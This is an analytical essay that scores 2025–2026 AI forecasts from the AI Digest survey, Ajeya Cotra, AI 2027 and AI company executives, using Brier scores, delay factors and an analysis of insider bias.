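The respondents were not typical of the public, or even of AI experts. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Those with such short timelines did about as well on the benchmark questions as everyone else. A comparison with a broader group may become possible. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a panel of experts, practiced forecasters and members of the public who forecast repeatedly, including on METR's time horizons.

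The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through the survey, which raised the best reported score from 2 to about 24 percent. The median forecast before the announcement was well below the final score and the median afterwards was somewhat above it, so combining the two groups produced a figure that was almost exactly right. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) notes that forecasts made after the o3 announcement generally predicted more progress. A fair ranking should therefore compare people who answered with the same information.

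Forecasters underestimated the best reported score on Cybench, a test of hacking, by 20 points. Epoch AI suggests that some of them expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny. Forecasting the best reported score therefore partly involves predicting what companies will choose to report.

The median revenue forecast of $16 billion was only about half of the actual figure, partly because the survey used an outdated starting value. That value, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, while Epoch AI puts the December total for the companies at about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4 (16 ÷ 4.7). The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated value accounts for about $6 billion of the $14 billion miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew by a factor of 4.8.

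Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. Across the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of these ranges contained it, which is very good calibration, though the share varied from 70 percent on Cybench to 87 percent on SWE-bench Verified. For revenue, only 58 percent of the ranges contained the answer. Errors on one question are not independent, because everyone is predicting the same event.

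The questions about OpenAI's ratings can be given Brier scores without translating words into numbers. The median respondent gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65 percent that the model autonomy rating would do the same, and 30 percent that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high. All three rose. The scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. They average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent each time.

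The scorer still had to make some judgments about these questions, even though their terms were written in advance. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its risk framework in April 2025, so a question about that rating has no answer. The RE-Bench result covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld figure from 66.3 to 72.6 percent after publishing its analysis. These problems are much smaller than deciding whose code Amodei meant.

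### Ajeya Cotra's scorecard

Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI forecasting, came third in the survey. She registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3, and later reviewed them on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, close to the median forecast, so her high rank did not come from predicting its growth.

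These results surprised her, because the usual view is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate AI's usefulness in the real world. She had misread the revenue question as being about the year's total, when it was about annualized revenue, which is December's revenue times twelve. The misreading probably made little difference, because she had reached her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was annualized. At the growth rate she expected, the corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of about $24 billion.

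In January 2026 Cotra published forecasts for ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five about an 80 percent chance and five harder ones about 20 percent. She reviewed them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Of the five easier tasks, she judged that AI had clearly done two, finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad. She thought it could probably make a simple visual novel and would likely be able to make a coherent four-minute video by December, but she couldn't tell whether it could organize a child's birthday party.

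AI had not clearly done any of the harder tasks, and it was still far from being able to organize a wedding. It was closest to writing a paper good enough for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions, but several people told Cotra that it could not explain its results well enough to write the paper. Her 20 percent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64 if the mathematics alone counts, or 0.04 if AI must also write a publishable paper and does not do so by the end of December.

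Cotra estimated that AI was reaching such tasks 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. She had also forecast that the longest 50 percent time horizon METR reported by the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, but by early March that seemed too low to her. In January she had warned that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, so a forecast with a precise number and date can still become hard to score if AI can do more than the test can measure.

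### How the authors of AI 2027 graded themselves

AI Futures Project gave the 2025 predictions in AI 2027 an overall pace multiplier of about 0.65 (1 would mean on schedule), but the individual results varied widely. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The score rose only to 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the predicted gain, and was still 80.9 percent at the end of the year. OpenAI's annualized revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than predicted.

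The grade for METR's 80 percent time horizon depends on which forecast the scorer uses. The real trend was running at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, so a year of predicted progress took about eleven and a half months. It was running at 0.66 times the pace of the trajectory on the graph that the group originally published, which means a predicted year took about eighteen months. The group says that the graph contained an error.

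The 1.04 grade is useful for judging whether the model was sound, and the 0.66 grade for judging what readers saw in April 2025. Amodei's forecast has to be judged as he worded it, so the published graph should count as the public forecast.

The lowest grade, 17 percent, was for uplift. One of the graders explains in a comment on Second Thoughts that this mostly reflects a change of mind about the level of uplift, not its rate of growth. The scenario came out before METR published its developer trial. AI Futures Project now thinks its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and puts uplift in late 2025 at about the level it had originally assumed for the start of the year.

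An invented example shows why this produces such a low grade. Suppose forecasters think AI multiplies output by 1.3 today and will multiply it by 1.5 in a year, but the true figures are 1.1 and 1.3. They predicted the increase of 0.2 correctly. But after a year the true figure has only reached 1.3, which was their estimate for the start, so the measured pace is zero.

Estimates of current uplift still differ. Kwa (2026) uses Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled its researchers' effective output. He assumes that the new code is, line for line, as good as the old and no more verbose, but others at METR reject his assumptions and conclusion. AI 2027 predicted a 1.9-fold uplift in AI software research by the end of 2026. Even if Kwa is right about individual researchers, that would not show that the prediction came true, because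 a shortage of computing power can hold back research even when people work faster.

The group graded its own scenario and had several chances to favor it, but does not seem to have used all of them. It preferred averaging by category, which gives 58 to 66 percent, to averaging the individual predictions, which gives 75 percent. It also published a spreadsheet of the predictions and outcomes, so others can make different choices. Its decision to put the 1.04 figure ahead of the 0.66 figure for time horizons is harder to defend.

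AI Digest ran the survey and asked everyone the same questions, so it provides an outside check. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that its staff members Jonas Vollmer, Thomas Larsen and Daniel Kokotajlo came 10th, 16th and 41st of 413. Among the 138 people who answered before o3, Kokotajlo came 8th. These are strong results, although they include only staff who agreed to publish their names. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and the other two on RE-Bench, in each case because they expected faster progress than occurred. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was also slower than in the scenario.

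In August 2026 AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the increase may come from changes in method. The group removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, and it began to estimate uplift inside AI companies separately from uplift for the public. Removing a bad miss, such as the one on SWE-bench Verified, raises the average even if progress has not sped up. The new range is therefore weak evidence that AI progress sped up after February.

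The update also found new misses. The biggest was public concern about AI, which had not risen in the poll that the scenario used. In the scenario, China brought its AI companies together in a national effort in mid-2026, but the group found no sign that this had happened. The scenario was roughly right that China's best models would be six months behind, since an analysis based on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities put the gap at about seven months.

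The group also keeps revising its longer forecasts. Its timelines lengthened during 2025 and shortened slightly in August 2026. On 10 November, AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at under 50 percent. He also argues that past failures of prediction matter less than what happens next. That is sensible advice about preparing for AI, but readers deciding how far to trust the new forecast still need the old one's score. Revising a forecast is good practice, and a scorer should grade each version from the date it appeared.

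### Which measures forecasters misjudged

| Type of measure | Forecasts were | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding benchmark | Too high | SWE-bench Verified, by 7 points in the survey and about 10 in AI 2027 |
| Hacking and computer-use benchmarks | Too low | Cybench by 20 points, OSWorld by about 13 |
| Machine-learning and mathematics benchmarks | About right for 2025 | RE-Bench and FrontierMath medians |
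| Range of tasks AI can do in 2026 | Too low so far | Cotra's estimate of 30 to 50 percent faster progress |
| AI company revenue | Too low | By about half in the survey, slightly in AI 2027 |
| Developers' speed with early-2025 AI | Too high | By 43 to 58 points in METR's trial |
| Public concern about AI | Too high | 2% against about 0.6% in the survey, and a miss in AI 2027 |

The errors in the benchmark forecasts may be related to each benchmark's starting score. SWE-bench Verified was already at 72 percent after o3, and some forecasters assumed it would quickly reach its ceiling. Cybench and OSWorld started at 35 percent or lower, which left far more room for a surprise. Five benchmarks are too few to establish a rule, and FrontierMath also started low, but the error in its combined median was not large.

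Forecasters expected too little revenue and too much help for developers. These errors are compatible because customers pay for AI according to what they believe it does for them, so revenue can grow quickly while the time saved is small or even negative. The developers in METR's trial thought that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time, and many of them kept using Cursor. Customers may also be paying for less effort, for work they would otherwise have skipped, or for newer tools that do save time.

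Good forecasts of benchmarks therefore lend only limited support to forecasts about jobs. The best-calibrated answers in the survey were about tests with clear tasks and automatic grading, while forecasts for the trial that measured ordinary work were off by more than 40 points. That was a single trial of 16 people using tools that are now old, and no later experiment has produced a reliable estimate.

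## Estimating how well calibrated company insiders are

Judging insiders as a group requires a sample of forecasts, and most available samples include few insiders. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Jessica Taylor grades twelve predictions about 2025. She marks one correct, one partly correct and ten false, though she calls one of the ten close and another only "likely false".

The correct prediction came from Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, who said that no single system would solve more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of the year. In nine of the ten false predictions, the forecaster expected too much of AI. In the tenth, Taylor herself expected too little, predicting in 2023 that AI would probably still fail at some word puzzles that people find easy.

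Only two of the twelve forecasters, Amodei and Musk, clearly worked at a frontier AI company when they made their predictions. Miles Brundage, who predicted that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would arrive in 2025, had already left OpenAI. Four others wrote under pseudonyms, and Taylor does not list affiliations, so the number of insiders could be slightly higher. Both clear insiders missed, but a forecaster who is right half the time would miss two predictions in a row a quarter of the time.

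Taylor's caveat that striking near-term predictions come mostly from optimists also applies here, and the effect can be large. Suppose 100 researchers privately estimate when AI will reach some milestone. Their estimates follow a bell curve with an average of 18 months, which turns out to be right, and a standard deviation of 6 months. If only the ten who expect it soonest speak in public, the average public forecast is about 7.5 months, which is more than ten months too early even though the researchers as a whole had no bias.

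Chief executives are different because interviewers constantly ask them for predictions, so they end up on record whether or not they are unusually optimistic. But journalists still choose which remarks to repeat, and striking dates make better headlines.

Insiders are also self-selected. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Some of those at AI companies said that "deep believers" often leave academia to join the labs. This would make insiders' private beliefs more optimistic, as well as their public statements.

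Choosing the people first and then collecting all their predictions reduces selection bias. A reader commenting on Taylor's review suggested a program that would do this for about 100 prominent people in AI and grade their predictions automatically.

### Counting hits

The insider forecasts already scored are a slightly better sample. Six of them have both a verdict and a probability, though a scorer had to supply the probability each time: Amodei's about 90 percent of code, Zuckerberg's about a mid-level engineer, Altman's about agents, Dean's about a junior engineer, Schrittwieser's about an eight-hour day, and OpenAI's about very small discoveries. The probabilities average 62 percent, so if the forecasters were well calibrated, we would expect three or four of the six forecasts to come true.

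Five of the six forecasts are hits on the looser readings, with Amodei's tested on Anthropic's merged code. Only one is a hit on the stricter readings, if "not shown" counts as a miss. If the six events were independent, well-calibrated forecasters would get five or more hits about 25 percent of the time, and one or none about 3 percent of the time. Insiders therefore look slightly too cautious on the looser readings and badly overconfident on the stricter ones.

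The events are not independent, though, because most of them depended on how quickly coding agents improved in 2025 and 2026. Suppose, for example, that insiders make ten predictions at 65 percent each and only two come true. If the ten events are independent, a well-calibrated group would get two or fewer right about 0.5 percent of the time. If the ten predictions amount to three independent events, the chance that none of them happens is 0.35³, or about 4 percent.

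A modest correlation is enough to reduce ten predictions to three. For *n* predictions with an average correlation of *r* between their outcomes, the hit rate is about as informative as one from

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent predictions. With ten predictions and a correlation of 0.26, this gives 3.

The number of independent events affects how strongly the results can indicate whether these "65 percent" forecasts come true 65 percent of the time or only 20 percent. If two of ten independent events happen as predicted, the results favor 20 percent by about 70 to 1. If none of three do, the ratio is 12 to 1. If all the predictions depend on a single event that doesn't happen, the ratio is only 2.3 to 1.

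### Comparing delays

The same forecasts can also be compared by their delay factor, which is the number of months an event took divided by the number predicted, both counted from the date of the forecast. A factor of 1 means the event happened on time, and 2 means it took twice as long as predicted. The delay factor is the inverse of AI Futures Project's pace multiplier.

The table uses the midpoint where a forecaster gave a range. "Or more" means the latest available evidence, usually from December 2026, did not show that the event had happened. "Or less" means the event happened before the deadline, but nobody recorded exactly when.

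| Forecast | Months predicted | Months taken, looser test | Factor | Months taken, stricter test | Factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code | 4.5 | 14–18 (Anthropic) | 3.1–4.0 | 21 or more (all professional code) | 4.7 or more |
| Amodei: AI may write essentially all code | 12 | 14 or more (Anthropic) | 1.2 or more | 21 or more (all professional code) | 1.8 or more |
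| Zuckerberg: AI writes most code for Llama research | 15 | About 6, if Meta kept pace with Google | 0.4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Zuckerberg: mid-level engineer | 12 | 12 or less | 1 or less | 23 or more | 1.9 or more |
| Altman: agents join the workforce | 12 | 12 or less | 1 or less | 23 or more | 1.9 or more |
| Dean: junior engineer | 12 | 12 or less | 1 or less | 19 or more | 1.6 or more |
| Schrittwieser: eight-hour days | 9 | 5 | 0.6 | 11–12 | 1.2–1.3 |
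| OpenAI: research intern (a target) | 11 | 11 | 1.0 | 14 or more | 1.3 or more |
| Musk: AI smarter than any single human | 12–24 | No looser test | None | 24–35 or more | About 1.5 or more |
| Amodei: AI does most software engineering | 9 | Unknown (Anthropic) | Unknown | 11 or more (whole profession) | 1.2 or more |
| Anthropic: powerful AI | About 22 | 21 so far | Not yet due | 21 so far | Not yet due |

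The factors run from 0.4 to nearly 5. On the looser tests, every forecast except Amodei's about code appears to have come true on time or early. On the stricter tests, every known factor is above 1, and most are lower bounds between 1.2 and 1.9. Leaving out the open forecasts would make insiders look better calibrated than they are, because the slowest events are the ones that have not happened yet. However, "not shown" is weaker than "did not happen", since AI may have been able to pass a test that nobody ran.

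The same delay also raises the factor more for a short forecast than for a long one. Being three months late adds about 0.7 to the factor for a 4.5-month forecast but only about 0.1 for a two-year forecast. Amodei's 90 percent forecast is the shortest in the table and has the largest factor.

### Why the dates were early

One explanation is that insiders overestimate how quickly other companies will adopt AI. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47 percent of developers used AI tools every day. Even if AI had written all of the daily users' code, it would have had to write 81 percent of everyone else's to reach 90 percent overall, assuming all developers write the same amount. Slow adoption therefore explains much of why Amodei's forecast failed for the whole profession, but not why Anthropic itself took three to four times as long as he expected.

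Generalizing from one's own workplace fits that delay better. AI was writing about 90 percent of the merged code on a few Anthropic teams by October 2025, seven months after the forecast. The company took another 7 to 11 months to reach that share. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its fastest teams would have been early by at least that much, which is most of Amodei's miss of 9.5 to 13.5 months. Engineers whose own code is entirely AI-written, like those in Nolan's article, could make the same mistake about their colleagues.

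Anthropic is also an unusual workplace. Business Standard reported that in April 2026 the company's own use of Claude, valued at customer prices, overtook its monthly spending on staff, excluding stock awards. That use grew more than 250-fold between January and September. Few other employers could afford to use AI so heavily, so what works at Anthropic may take years to spread.

People can judge their own work accurately and still misjudge overall progress. Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up at about 12 times in METR's polls, but on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, its models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The two numbers measure different things, but an employee who expected research to speed up as much as her own work would predict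 dates that were much too early.

The effect of incentives is harder to test because nobody can see what an executive privately believes. The financial pressure is large. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that AI companies need to raise another $20 billion every year, and that managing investors' expectations is key to doing so.

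If fundraising were the main cause of bad forecasts, the people who raise the money should make the worst ones. Amodei and Musk fit this pattern, and the researchers Dean and Schrittwieser did better. But Altman also raises enormous sums, and he hedged his forecasts with "may" and "plausible", while Zuckerberg may have been too cautious about code. The sample is too small to separate the effects of incentives from those of personality.

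The evidence that incentives affect how insiders describe the present is somewhat better. The figure Amodei gave on stage in October 2025 was well above what Anthropic could later document. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, says he does trust precise statements in Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models, because they are subject to more safeguards against false claims. But a formal document can still serve as marketing. Infobae cites a trade publication's point that the 90 percent figure in Anthropic's stock-market filing also advertises Claude Code, which the company sells.

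Forecasters can also give early dates because they want to warn people. Amodei made his 90 percent forecast while discussing threats to jobs, and Brundage was worried about a disaster. Someone who thinks it is worse to prepare too late than too early may mention the earliest date he finds plausible. Suppose his median is twelve months away but he says "it could be six", and the event happens after twelve. A listener who took six as the median will calculate a delay factor of 2, even though his private estimate was exactly right.

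Vague wording hides errors, though it probably doesn't cause them. *2025 in AI predictions* records a 2025 prediction by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, that by the end of 2026 AI would "basically" be able to act over "infinitely long time horizons". No test can last forever, so whether the prediction counts as correct depends entirely on how loosely the scorer reads "basically".

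Even a numerical forecast can be hard to score when news outlets report the same result differently. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* covered the same report, in which Anthropic published its figures for May 2026. Both articles gave the share of production code as more than 80 percent, but a forecast of 90 percent would look right to someone who read only The Decoder's headline and wrong to someone who read only The Next Web's.

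More precise wording has a drawback too, because it can make a forecast less relevant. One of Field and colleagues' participants made a similar point about regulation, saying that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger it is supposed to catch. Schrittwieser's eight-hour forecast is easy to check, but whether AI can replace an engineer matters more.

Finally, companies can work to meet their own targets and judge the results themselves, so OpenAI's announcement of its research intern in the month Altman had named is not surprising. But setting a target does not guarantee success, since at least one Meta division was not tracking its own target for AI-assisted code.

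Generalizing from the fastest teams therefore seems the best explanation for the delay at Anthropic. Slow adoption elsewhere seems to explain much of the additional delay across the profession. Incentives may have made both errors worse.

### What insiders know

The strongest reason to listen to insiders is that they see models before anyone else. The Anthropic models behind the recent speed-up were unreleased, according to The Indian Express, and one had finished training in July 2026, about four months before METR published its findings.

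Insiders also have better data. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the most informative evidence about AI's role in research, such as internal productivity measures and records of code changes, belongs to the companies. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies. He also acknowledged that Anthropic's redactions made METR's work harder to check.

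This advantage may grow. Of the 20 people who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to restrict models that can do AI research to internal use, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly.

When insiders were wrong, they had also often predicted the right direction but expected the change too soon, as Claude's growing share of Anthropic's code shows. One former employee of an AI company told Field and colleagues that people inside the labs remember that the arguments for a slowdown from two and four years earlier turned out to be false.

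Some outsiders have been too pessimistic. Respondents to the AI 2025 Forecasting Survey underestimated AI companies' revenue, and Epoch AI cites a study in which biology experts and experienced forecasters drastically underestimated how much AI would help people with biological tasks.

However, being right about direction is weak evidence that a forecaster's dates are reliable. Two people who predicted in March 2025 that AI would write most of Anthropic's code, one within three months and the other within ten years, would both have been right about the direction. Anyone who keeps predicting that something will happen soon will eventually be right, if it happens at all. An employer deciding how many junior programmers to hire next year needs to know whether to expect the change in three months or ten years.

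Access to unreleased models should help most with forecasts about the next few months at the forecaster's own company. On the charitable reading, Amodei's forecast was of this kind, yet it has the largest delay factor in the table. Insiders also may not have looked carefully at the data they have, as the Anthropic employee who claimed 90 percent for the whole company showed.

According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that the data it uses to judge its rate of progress arrive late, so it might not recognize a sharp acceleration until after it has happened.

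### Insiders and outsiders on the same question

Few studies directly compare company insiders with outsiders. Field and colleagues come closest. Their participants included seven researchers from frontier companies, four former employees and nine academics. Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Academics also described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said that anyone who raised the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups may therefore feel pressure from their colleagues, in opposite directions.

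These answers contain no probabilities to score, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. But 15 participants, including both optimists and sceptics, distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. The agents that later tried to write two NeurIPS papers did well at engineering and badly at research judgment, which supports that shared view but not either group's timeline.

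In October 2025, Greenblatt, who worked outside the companies, expected AI to be writing 90 percent of Anthropic's merged code in 2 to 8 months, with a midpoint of 5. It took 7 to 11 months, so his delay factor is between 1.4 and 2.2. That is better than Amodei's 3.1 to 4.0, although Greenblatt had seven more months of evidence. AI 2027, also written outside the companies, had a factor of about 1.5 on its predictions for 2025. Some of the delay is therefore common to people who expect rapid progress, whether or not they work at an AI company.

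An insider may do better on time horizons. *2025 in AI predictions* reports that Greenblatt expected METR's 50 percent horizon to double about every 170 days and reach two weeks around the start of 2028. The best models can now reportedly finish tasks that take a person about one work week. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will reach two work weeks in the spring of 2027, well before he forecast. Schrittwieser, who extrapolated the same chart from inside Anthropic, was early on the 50 percent test and only a few months late on the 80 percent test.

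Another comparison, from a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), cannot be scored yet. Participants estimated the probability that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20 percent, and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong track records, gave 8 percent. The experts will score 1.3 bits better than the superforecasters if this happens and 0.2 bits worse if it does not. The experts were not necessarily insiders, so the result will be only indirect evidence about company staff.

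None of the executives scored here appears to have said publicly that one of these forecasts was wrong. Zuckerberg's July 2026 remark to Meta's staff came closest, but it was about different expectations. Those who have publicly graded their own forecasts, including Taylor, Cotra and AI Futures Project, mostly work outside the companies. Greenblatt worried that his criticism of Amodei might discourage executives from making specific predictions, and promised in his post for Redwood Research to praise those who make meaningful short-term ones.

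### Adjusting an insider's date

The right correction depends on the kind of claim. The multipliers below are judgments based on about ten forecasts. They apply to the time between the original statement and the predicted date.

| Kind of claim | Delay factors so far | Suggested adjustment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI succeeds at a stated rate on defined tasks | 0.6–1.3 | Keep the date |
| A company meets a target that it judges itself | 1.0 by the company's definition | Keep the date, but expect a modest version |
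| AI does a given share of work at the speaker's company | 0.4–4.0 | Multiply by 1 to 3 |
| AI does a whole job with little supervision | 1.2–1.9 or more | Multiply by at least 2 |
| AI changes most companies or a whole profession | 1.2–4.7 or more | Multiply by at least 3 |

Probabilities need adjusting too. Suppose a reader initially trusts an insider's "65 percent" as much as if she had already seen six such forecasts with 3.9 hits. Adding the six actual forecasts, which had one hit on the stricter readings, gives 4.9 hits in 12, or 41 percent. If the actual forecasts amount to only three independent events, they count for half as much, and the result is 4.4 in 9, or 49 percent. She should therefore give a strict reading of "I think we'll be there by then" a probability of roughly 40 to 50 percent. On a loose reading, the record doesn't justify going below 65 percent.

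These corrections could soon be too large. Most of the delay factors come from forecasts made in 2025, and if Anthropic's models keep improving at nearly twice their earlier rate, the predicted events could happen by dates that once looked too early.

OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 belongs in two rows of the table. Altman announced it in October 2025, 29 months before the deadline. OpenAI may well announce success on time, but a system that does a researcher's whole job with little supervision would arrive around August 2030 if it took twice those 29 months.

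The same caution applies to dates that others repeat. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) states that AI companies expect to complete "Handoff", when AI agents develop their successors without any human involvement, between 2027 and 2028. One of its two sources for this is the OpenAI post containing the March 2028 goal, so at least part of this expectation is a target. By contrast, according to Infobae's account of Anthropic's filing, the company does not expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible.
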